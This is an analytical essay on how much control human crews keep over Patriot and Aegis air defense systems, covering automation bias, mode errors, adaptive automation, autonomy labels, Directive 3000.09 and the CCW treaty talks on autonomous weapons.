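Switching to semi-automatic mode saves four aircraft with an expert crew and none with a poorly trained one. The poorly trained crew has a human in the loop for every launch, but that person only adds a delay. The mode alone is therefore not enough to tell how much control people have. The table also leaves out missiles that a crew wrongly refuses to engage. In a heavy attack, the harm from those missiles could outweigh the benefit of the expert crew's caution.

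Nobody has published real figures on how often Patriot crews catch mistakes. Hawley's team studied two shootdowns after they happened, which can reveal causes but not rates. The shootdowns also confirmed what Hawley already believed. The PDB-6 test is better evidence, because similar errors appeared again with other crews.

He is less sure how to solve the problem. He calls for longer training on hard cases, but also writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for supervising a nearly autonomous system. He considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. If he is right, training would narrow the gap between the nominal mode and actual control but not close it.

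### Automation bias in the laboratory

The crew studies found that operators accepted the computer's labels too readily. Experiments can test this by making the computer wrong on purpose.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. They worked sometimes without help, sometimes with an aid that only organized the information, and sometimes with one of three aids that recommended a choice. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

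Correct advice from the aids made people faster, but wrong advice made their decisions less accurate. When the aids were right 80% of the time, a mistake did more harm if the aid recommended a choice than if it only organized the information. When they were right 60% of the time, mistakes by both kinds of aid worsened performance. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give people tools for inspecting the raw data instead.

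The difference probably arises because a person given a recommendation can skip the comparison that would expose the error. Patriot's identity labels are closer to recommendations than to organized information. In 2003, operators avoided a second F/A-18 shootdown by looking at the flight data behind the label.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish two ways an aid can fail people who rely on it. It can give incorrect advice, which invites automation bias, or give none when it should, which exposes complacency. In air defense, the first happens when a system labels a friendly aircraft hostile, and the second when an Aegis drop-track rule removes a real missile from the screen. Requiring approval for each launch gives the crew a chance to catch the wrong label, but it does not help with the missing missile, because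 there is no launch to approve.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for soldiers, a short course could leave a crew with the level of knowledge at which automation bias is greatest. But the participants were members of the public, and general knowledge about AI differs from knowing how a particular radar misclassifies aircraft.

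Automation bias is only one way a crew can go wrong. On the Vincennes, for example, more trust in the system's data would have helped.

### Mode error

A crew can know a system well and still act on a wrong belief about which mode it is in. Sarter and Woods (1995) studied this problem in airliner cockpits in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* A mode error happens when a person loses track of the mode and does something that would be right in a different one. It can happen only if the same action has different effects in different modes.

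Early automatic devices had few modes, changed them only when the user asked, and usually revealed a mistake quickly. Sarter and Woods identify three changes that made errors more likely:

- **Many modes.** Designers offered several ways to do each task and spread the indications of what was active over several displays.
- **Indirect effects.** A mode could change because the aircraft reached a programmed height or because the software was protecting it, without any action by the pilot at that moment.
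- **Weak feedback.** An error might have no visible effect for a long time, and the displays showed the machine's status without making clear what it would do next.

The crash of an airliner short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 illustrates the danger of changing modes unknowingly. Pilots could put this type of aircraft into "open descent" mode in three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude it had been approaching. The pilot apparently did this without knowing that it would change the mode. The engines went to idle, and the automation held the selected speed by descending steeply. The crew realized what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

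Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulator through situations designed to expose gaps in their knowledge. During an aborted takeoff, 13 of them did not realize that the automatic throttle controlled the engines. Only four responded entirely correctly, and one of them followed the standard procedure without understanding why it worked. Three pilots could explain the modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Fourteen suggested at least one way of leaving the approach mode that would not have worked.

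Practice reduced simpler errors. Five of the six pilots who had only just trained on this kind of cockpit entered a new target at least once but forgot to activate the mode that would follow it. Two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. An Aegis crew could similarly write a doctrine statement and forget to activate it, leaving the ship without a defense its officers thought it had.

Air defense systems meet all three conditions for mode errors: many modes, indirect changes and weak feedback. On Patriot, two engagement modes, two identification modes, three weapons control statuses and two launcher statuses make 24 combinations, or 72 with the three sets of identification scores. Some settings change indirectly, as when a battalion operator alters a battery's weapons control status. The feedback can also be weak. Patriot's launch countdown, for example, means something different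 in each engagement mode. The order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 was a mode error of this sort. Sarter and Woods note that sharing a system makes its state harder to follow, because one person may not see what another has changed.

Their simplest remedy is to have fewer modes, though they recognize that customers want flexibility. They also suggest displays that show what the automation will do next, and sounds or touch signals for mode changes because operators' eyes are already busy. They are more skeptical about forcing functions, which block an action until the user corrects a problem, because the machine must correctly infer the user's intent or it will interrupt too often. Patriot's Weapon Safe setting avoids this difficulty by requiring consent every time, which makes it slower.

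### Adaptable and adaptive automation

In adaptable automation, a person changes how much the machine does. In adaptive automation, the machine makes the change itself, usually because it estimates that the person has too much or too little to do. The operating modes of Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and, as far as is known, Iron Dome are adaptable. Adaptive versions exist mainly in research, and the most relevant come from the Dutch defense laboratory TNO.

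De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, built their system around tracks. The operator and the computer each classify and identify every track, and the system stores their conclusions separately, so the computer's are always available, even when the operator is in charge. Automation can then increase for some tracks and tasks without changing for the whole ship.

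| Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its view when asked | Decides |
| Consent | Points out where its view differs from the operator's | Decides, and reconsiders if warned |
| Veto | Acts, and announces what it is doing | Can intervene |
| System | Acts without announcing it | Has handed over the task |

For an engagement, "veto" corresponds to automatic mode. "Consent" is a misleading name, since the operator receives a warning about a disagreement rather than consenting to a machine's proposal. That warning is more than a Patriot operator gets when approving each target in the queue with a button. Making the operator form a view first takes time, but it is a sensible defense against automation bias.

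If the operator overlooks an urgent track, such as a missile that nobody has engaged by a certain range, the computer can act on just that track. If the operator is overloaded, it takes over more tracks, preferably those the operator can stop handling with the least harm to their picture of the situation. When things become quiet, it should hand the work back so that the operator doesn't lose that picture.

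Overload is hard to measure. Heart rate and similar signals lag behind events, and they can show strain in a person who is coping by working harder. Reaction times vary widely, and only a few can be measured in any one minute. The TNO researchers therefore combined reaction times with the number of disagreements between operator and computer, and added an estimate based on the number of tracks and how many were ambiguous.

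They checked that estimate with 18 university students, who defended a simulated ship in three scenarios of 9, 19 and 34 tracks. Between one and 16 of the tracks behaved as hostile. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and their ratings rose significantly with each increase in tracks. This supports the estimate, though almost any theory would probably predict a higher workload with 34 tracks, nearly half of them hostile, than with nine.

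Four warfare officers and four of their assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy took part in a second trial. Each spent one day in training and another on simulated missions of about 20 minutes, some against conventional threats and others against smugglers who might be terrorists. The adaptive system clearly improved performance, but the participants' ratings of workload and trust did not change. De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx (2010), in *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, describe what seems to be the same trial. They report a gain in efficiency of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated, asymmetrical scenarios, with no negative side effects found.

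These are large effects, and serving sailors are much better subjects than students, but there were only eight of them. A problem that affected three officers in ten would be absent from a group of eight about 6% of the time by chance. Greater efficiency also doesn't show that officers would shoot at fewer wrong targets.

### What switching gains and costs

Changing the level of automation makes most sense when the workload changes quickly. In the model that De Greef and Arciszewski use, a person should be busy no more than 70 to 80% of the time. If a new track needs attention every 12 seconds and takes nine seconds to handle, the operator is busy 75% of the time. If a raid brings a track every six seconds, the work would take 150% of the available time, and the operator would fall further behind with each track. Giving half the tracks to the computer brings the load back to 75%. If the computer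 kept half the tracks after the raid, the operator's load would fall below 40%, which could lead to boredom.

De Greef and Arciszewski cite studies in which adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness, reduced workload and preserved skills. People can also choose levels sensibly themselves. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, most experienced pilots programmed a more automated descent at high altitude, where they had time, and preferred simpler controls near the ground, where programming would have kept their heads down for too long. Pilots new to this kind of cockpit took these circumstances into account less.

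Adaptable automation at first adds work for an operator who is already overloaded. If changing the mode takes 15 seconds in the raid above, two or three more tracks arrive before the operator's workload starts to fall. De Greef and Arciszewski think an overloaded operator would probably neglect to change the mode. They consider a colleague or supervisor more likely to notice the overload, but that person needs some independent measure of the operator's load.

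Adaptive automation removes that task, but the operator has to notice when the machine has changed the mode, the indirect effect that Sarter and Woods found so troublesome. Whenever the computer returns control, the operator also has to learn about the tracks it has been handling, at a moment the operator didn't choose. No such problems appeared in the Dutch trial, but its officers had just spent a day learning the system.

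Letting software decide when to take over also conflicts with the rules on who may permit automatic fire. A captain who forbids Auto-Special statements would be unlikely to accept a computer that activates one because the tactical action officer seems busy. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009), users set upper and lower limits for the automation in advance. A captain could then let the computer take over identifying neutral aircraft during a raid, which would relieve the crew of routine work, but never the decision to fire. If a raid might be too fast for people to make the firing decisions, the captain would have to choose between raising the limit beforehand and accepting that some missiles may go unengaged.

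### What simulators leave out

Experiments on this subject are small. The studies of Dutch sailors, students and airline pilots had eight, 18 and 20 participants respectively. Hancock's *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 professional pilots in a flight simulation that varied how much of the work of identifying targets and releasing weapons the computer did. Groups of this size can reveal large differences between designs but provide little evidence about rare mistakes.

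Rare mistakes are hard to reproduce in experiments. The aids in the 2007 targeting experiment were wrong at least one time in five so that researchers would have enough errors to count. A system in service should be wrong far less often, and a crew that has seen it succeed thousands of times may trust it more than any participant would. Wickens and colleagues come closer to service conditions by studying the first failure after a run of correct performance. But each participant provides only one such observation, so these studies need many participants.

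Short sessions also leave out most of the 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom that Vane described. The Dutch naval scenarios lasted about 20 minutes and were all designed to keep the officers busy, so they can't show whether someone in the fifth hour of an uneventful watch would notice that the computer had changed a setting. Hawley adds that extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most, are the hardest to create in training simulators.

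Questioning operators is no substitute for testing them. Army testers relied heavily on questionnaires to judge how soldiers affected Patriot's performance, but soldiers new to a function don't know what they have missed. Some of the airline pilots were surprised to learn how little they understood about modes they had flown with for years.

Simulators can hardly reproduce fear, and it is also unclear how fear would change the results. A frightened crew might accept the computer's advice more readily because there is no time to argue, or might trust a shipmate's shout more than the screen. Participants also get better information than crews can count on in combat. The Dutch sailors could type a question to the coastguard or an aircraft and an experimenter would reply, but a crew under attack may get no answer in time.

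## What changeable modes imply for fixed autonomy levels

A fixed-level scheme gives each weapon system one grade of autonomy, but an air defense crew can make that grade wrong in a second by switching the system to another mode. An officer at another headquarters can sometimes change the mode remotely.

The difficulty is that a level does not describe a whole system. It describes one function, applied to one track, at one moment. A Patriot battery can leave identification to the computer while its operators order each launch, so its functions have different levels. An Aegis ship with an Auto-Special statement active may fire by itself on a sea-skimming missile and leave an airliner to the crew, so two tracks on one screen have different levels. And a battery that waits for an order at two o'clock may not wait at half past. The level is therefore better written as

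L(f, k, t)

where f is the function, k the track and t the time. Crews can change all three, because they choose which functions to hand over, for which tracks and when. A single grade is accurate only if L never varies. That may be true of a simple mine, but it is true of hardly any air defense system.

Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 paper separates three things that people call autonomy: the relationship between the human and the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision that the machine takes over. These can vary independently. A toaster and a land mine both run on simple switches once someone has set them, but a mistake by the mine is far worse. Switching a Patriot battery from semi-automatic to automatic changes the operator's relationship to the machine but not the machine's complexity. Changing the weapons control status from tight to free changes neither, but it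 lets the battery fire on unidentified aircraft, which is closest to a change in the type of decision. An autonomy scale that combines the three can't show which one has changed.

A defender of fixed levels can reply that a scheme only needs a rule for choosing which value of L to record. The rule could be to label the system by its highest mode, its default mode, or the mode in use. The label could instead be a profile that lists each permitted mode, its conditions, and who may authorize it.

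### One hour at a Patriot battery

Suppose a battery is defending an airfield, and its unit's standing procedure makes semi-automatic the normal engagement mode. The launchers are ready, identification is automatic, and the settings work as described in the Army's 1987 manual.

At 0200 the battery is in semi-automatic mode under weapons tight. At 0220 the battalion passes on a warning of a ballistic missile attack, and the crew turns the engagement switch to automatic. At 0232 cruise missiles are reported behind the ballistic ones, and the regional air defense commander orders weapons free, which the battalion sets from its own console. By 0240 the attack seems to be over and friendly fighters are coming home, so the battalion changes the status to weapons hold, but nobody turns the engagement switch back to semi-automatic.

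| Time | Engagement switch | Weapons control status | Hostile track, if nobody acts | Unknown track, if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0200–0220 | Semi-automatic | Tight | No launch | No launch |
| 0220–0232 | Automatic | Tight | The system fires | No launch |
| 0232–0240 | Automatic | Free | The system fires | The system fires |
| 0240–0300 | Automatic | Hold | No launch | No launch |

Suppose a friendly fighter with a dead transponder comes within reach at a random moment in this hour, and the computer labels it unknown. In 52 of the 60 minutes, the system will not fire on it without an order. In the other eight, about 13% of the hour, the system will fire unless an operator stops it. If the computer labels the fighter hostile instead, then for 20 minutes, a third of the hour, the system will fire unless an operator stops it.

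### Four labels for the same hour

If the battery is labeled by its highest mode, it counts as an automatic system, the sixth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, for all 60 minutes. A cautious outsider would want this label because the crew could switch to that mode in a second. But the label is accurate only for the 20 minutes in which the system could fire without an order, and it doesn't show that unidentified aircraft were at risk for eight minutes.

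If the battery is classified by its default mode, it is semi-automatic for the whole hour. That fairly describes how this crew spends most nights, but it omits the 20 minutes that matter most to a nearby pilot. The classification also depends on who writes the procedure. The Army apparently reversed its advice on automatic mode in the 1980s, which would have moved the same equipment up a level, and a government that wanted a lower level could get one by editing the manual.

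Labeling by the mode in use describes the events more closely, as 20 minutes of semi-automatic operation and 40 of automatic. It still misses both changes the battalion made, because the engagement switch did not move. A log would show "automatic" both at 0235, when the system would have fired on an unidentified aircraft, and at 0250, when it would have fired on nothing. Recording what would happen to a track if nobody acted would fix this, but that produces the last two columns of the table, which are no longer a single label. The mode in use is also unknown until the event, so it can't help anyone decide whether to buy or permit a system. Afterwards, establishing it depends on data recorders, which were not working in the 2003 F/A-18 case.

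A profile for this battery might look like this:

| Permitted setting | Condition | Who may authorize it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic, weapons tight | Normal operation | Tactical control officer |
| Automatic, weapons tight | Warning of a missile attack | Tactical control officer, who informs the battalion |
| Automatic, weapons free | One stated area, ten minutes at most, no friendly aircraft due | Regional air defense commander |
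| Any engagement mode, weapons hold | Friendly aircraft returning | Battalion |

The profile shows that unidentified aircraft may be at risk, for how long and on whose order. An investigator could also check the hour's events against it. The eight minutes under weapons free are within the ten-minute limit, but the condition about friendly aircraft would lead the investigator to ask whether the fighters were already due at 0238, a question none of the other labels would raise.

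The profile records what was permitted, so it doesn't show what the crew did or whether an operator in semi-automatic mode examined a track before pressing the button. A poorly trained crew may have no more actual control in that mode than in automatic. Profiles are also hard to rank. If one battery may fire automatically on missiles for an hour and another on aircraft for five minutes, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be before saying which battery is more autonomous. Armed forces also tend to classify the thresholds and conditions that make a profile informative.

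Of the four, the default mode seems the least useful. The profile is the best guide for a commander or an investigator. If someone needs a single label, the highest mode is the safest choice.

### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is closest to the highest-mode rule, but it borrows from the profile. The policy dates from November 2012, and its current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one designed so that operators can step in and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is one whose makers and users intend it to engage only the individual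 targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

Patriot can select and engage targets in automatic mode, so on this definition it is an autonomous weapon system even while its crew is ordering every launch. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 wording makes clear that a weapon with any autonomous mode needs a review. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and he gives Aegis and Patriot as examples of systems whose modes differ in autonomy. For this review, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the services field it.

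Aegis and Patriot can probably still avoid that review. The Pentagon exempts operator-supervised systems that engage equipment, not people, when they are used for local defense of staffed installations or platforms with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Directive therefore covers a system based on its capabilities but exempts it based on how the Pentagon intends to use it.

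How a crew actually uses the system affects its classification much less. Suppose a Patriot crew left its battery in automatic mode and a lone aircraft approached from 100 km away. This would be neither a saturation attack nor a very urgent one, but the crew's choice would not bring the system back for review, because the intended use has not changed. Other passages require the crew to act with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The exemption clearly covers a battery protecting an airfield, but it may not cover one protecting a city, since a city is not obviously an installation.

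Another borderline case is a commander approving fire on a whole raid with one order. In 2023 the Pentagon defined a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, and excluded general classes of target. An operator who approves firing on four missiles on the screen together has therefore selected a group, and the engagement is semi-autonomous. If the ship fires on the same four missiles under an Aegis statement that covers anything faster than 600 metres per second, the engagement is autonomous, because the statement describes a class.

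The Directive covers modes more fully in its rules on testing and displays. The Pentagon's test office can order separate tests of each new or revised "operating state", and a change in how a system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such a display at the battalion command post might have warned the tactical director in 2003 that bringing a launcher to ready would let it fire.

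Testing by state is a sensible answer to changeable modes, but it takes a lot of work. From each of Patriot's 24 combinations of settings, a crew or its battalion can change one setting in five ways, so there are 120 single changes to check, even without considering two at once. The worst moment in the 2003 F/A-18 case was one of these changes.

### The 2026 revision

This policy is due to change. A presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5 and gives a 90-day deadline, which passed on September 3, with yearly reviews afterward. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and no new text seems to be public.

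A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary of defense, worried about the risks a rapid update could pose to US troops, allies and partners (Gallego 2026). He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. For air defense, testing each operating state is the obvious candidate for shortening, because it takes a long time and most of the states look unimportant until an accident.

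CSIS wants to go further and treat the whole kill chain, including its software, as a weapon system in its own right. Patriot partly supports this, since the battalion made two of the three changes in the invented hour, and a label for the battery alone leaves those out. But a kill chain has more functions than a battery and more people who can change settings, so a single level would fit it even less well. In Just Security, Tan asks only for tighter definitions. People use "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, and Tan thinks this could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

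### Where a fixed label works

Procurement provides the strongest case for giving a system a fixed autonomy level. Officials decide whether to buy a system years before any crew chooses a mode, and they buy the automatic mode whether or not anyone uses it. The system may later pass to a less cautious commander or to another government. Among the countries that operate Patriot, the equipment's capabilities also vary less than the uses their procedures allow. Testers also have reason to begin with the most automatic mode, because a fault in that mode can kill someone before an operator reacts, even if crews use it for only a few minutes a year.

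Law also needs fixed categories, since it must specify when a duty applies. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the Directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, covers notification of such waivers. If a weapon moved in and out of the category that requires review whenever its crew turned a switch, nobody could say whether a waiver had taken place. Similarly, an arms inspector could perhaps establish that a battery has an automatic mode, but not that the crew kept it off at a particular time.

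These are good reasons to use the highest mode to decide which systems need a review, but not to measure how much control people had over a shot. Aegis and Patriot would both be labeled "autonomous", yet USS Gettysburg apparently fired on the captain's decision in 2024, while the Patriot battery that destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003 fired without a separate order. The label would also do little to distinguish air defense systems from one another, because most of them have supervised autonomous modes. Useful distinctions would have to come from the conditions on use.

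### Has air defense lowered the standard of control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), international relations researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts use the same systems to argue that states have been setting the standard for acceptable human control through decades of air defense practice, with little public debate. As designers automated more of the engagement, crews moved from operating to supervising, and militaries came to treat a supervisor at a console as sufficient. In their view, control over a particular shot is meaningful only if the operators understand how the system picks targets and where it fails, know enough about the situation, and have the time and ability to question the machine's choice. They find that operators have often lacked these in practice, citing cases such as Iran Air Flight 655 and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

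There is evidence for part of this, since US officials do use air defense as a precedent. DefenseScoop (2023) quoted Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, as saying that the department had been integrating autonomous systems "for decades", citing Aegis and Phalanx, and had kept getting better at it. She was answering questions about a program to field thousands of cheap drones, but she also said that those drones were not synonymous with autonomous weapons. Work reasons similarly from what he counts as eight decades of experience with weapons that have some autonomous functions.

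The usual answer is that missile defense is a special case because the targets are machines, the defended place is known, people are on site, and no human could react quickly enough. Accepting an automatic mode under these conditions implies nothing about whether to accept a drone that hunts for people in a town. Work thinks it especially important that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

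This answer is sound as long as crews use the mode only in the special case, and they have not always done so. In 1987 the Army recommended automatic mode for a war against aircraft. In 2003 batteries were in automatic mode when there were few missiles to stop and many friendly aircraft in the sky. Written policy has also broadened the special case. Scharre notes that the 2012 Directive exempted supervised defenses from senior review only if people were in the same place as the weapon and could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version also exempts networked defenses located away from the people supervising them, and weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks, so the Pentagon could put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without senior review.

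The standard has moved in both directions. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US military took engagement authority away from Patriot crews and later added the Weapon Safe setting, which requires consent to each engagement. Work describes a US weapon outside air defense, LOCAAS, that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack what it found. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared that it would hit the wrong things. That decision suggests that air defense had not simply made machine targeting acceptable.

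Bode and Watts are probably right that practice has shaped what militaries regard as normal supervision, and the 2003 inquiries support their point that supervisors could do little. Their claim about the general standard is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what states would have demanded without Patriot and Aegis. A fixed label adds to the problem that worries them, because when officials say that the military has long used "autonomous weapons" such as Aegis, listeners may not learn that its crews often keep the launch key off.

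### Draft treaty definitions

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. They still have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March. The closest they have is a draft by the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.

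The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers any combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The word "can" again suggests classifying a system by its highest mode. A system qualifies even if an operator has set the target parameters, as an Aegis crew does in a doctrine statement. It also qualifies if it only destroys objects, so interceptors count despite the word "lethal" in the group's name. On a plain reading, Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx all qualify, and so does Iron Dome if it has an automatic mode.

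The draft does not name any of them, but it leaves room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", where states could insert an exception for missile defense. Campaigners use a slightly different definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. This definition is based on what a weapon does, so a Patriot battery might fall under it at 0235 but not at 0210.

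The rules in the expert group's draft resemble a profile much more than its definition does. Under them, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system can carry out by itself, and make sure people can deactivate it in time. In the invented hour, those limits would mostly affect the eight minutes under weapons free. States should also ensure a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. That requirement could be a problem for adaptive automation like the Dutch naval prototype, in which the computer takes over tracks when it estimates that the operator is overloaded. Its designers might reply that users set the limits beforehand.

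From August 31 to September 4, 2026, the group held its last meeting before the treaty's review conference. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that Brazil and Canada saw the revised text as a basis for agreement and that Switzerland thought it could be one. With a day and a half left, the chair asked delegates not to discuss paragraph 25, which the numbering suggests is the definition itself, because he was still working on it. In a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the text's references to control do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A crew that activates an automatic mode and then watches would easily meet the control requirement as Turkey reads it.

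The review conference opened on November 16. Human Rights Watch and other groups wanted it to approve a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian and the Associated Press, reported that the United States did not support binding rules either, while more than 100 states wanted a new treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block negotiations.

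Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, although its crews use Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles. It may expect any treaty to exempt missile defense, or to permit it within limits on time and place. The Pentagon's policy classifies a Patriot battery whose crew approves every launch as an autonomous weapon system, but without an agreed definition, other governments can classify it differently.
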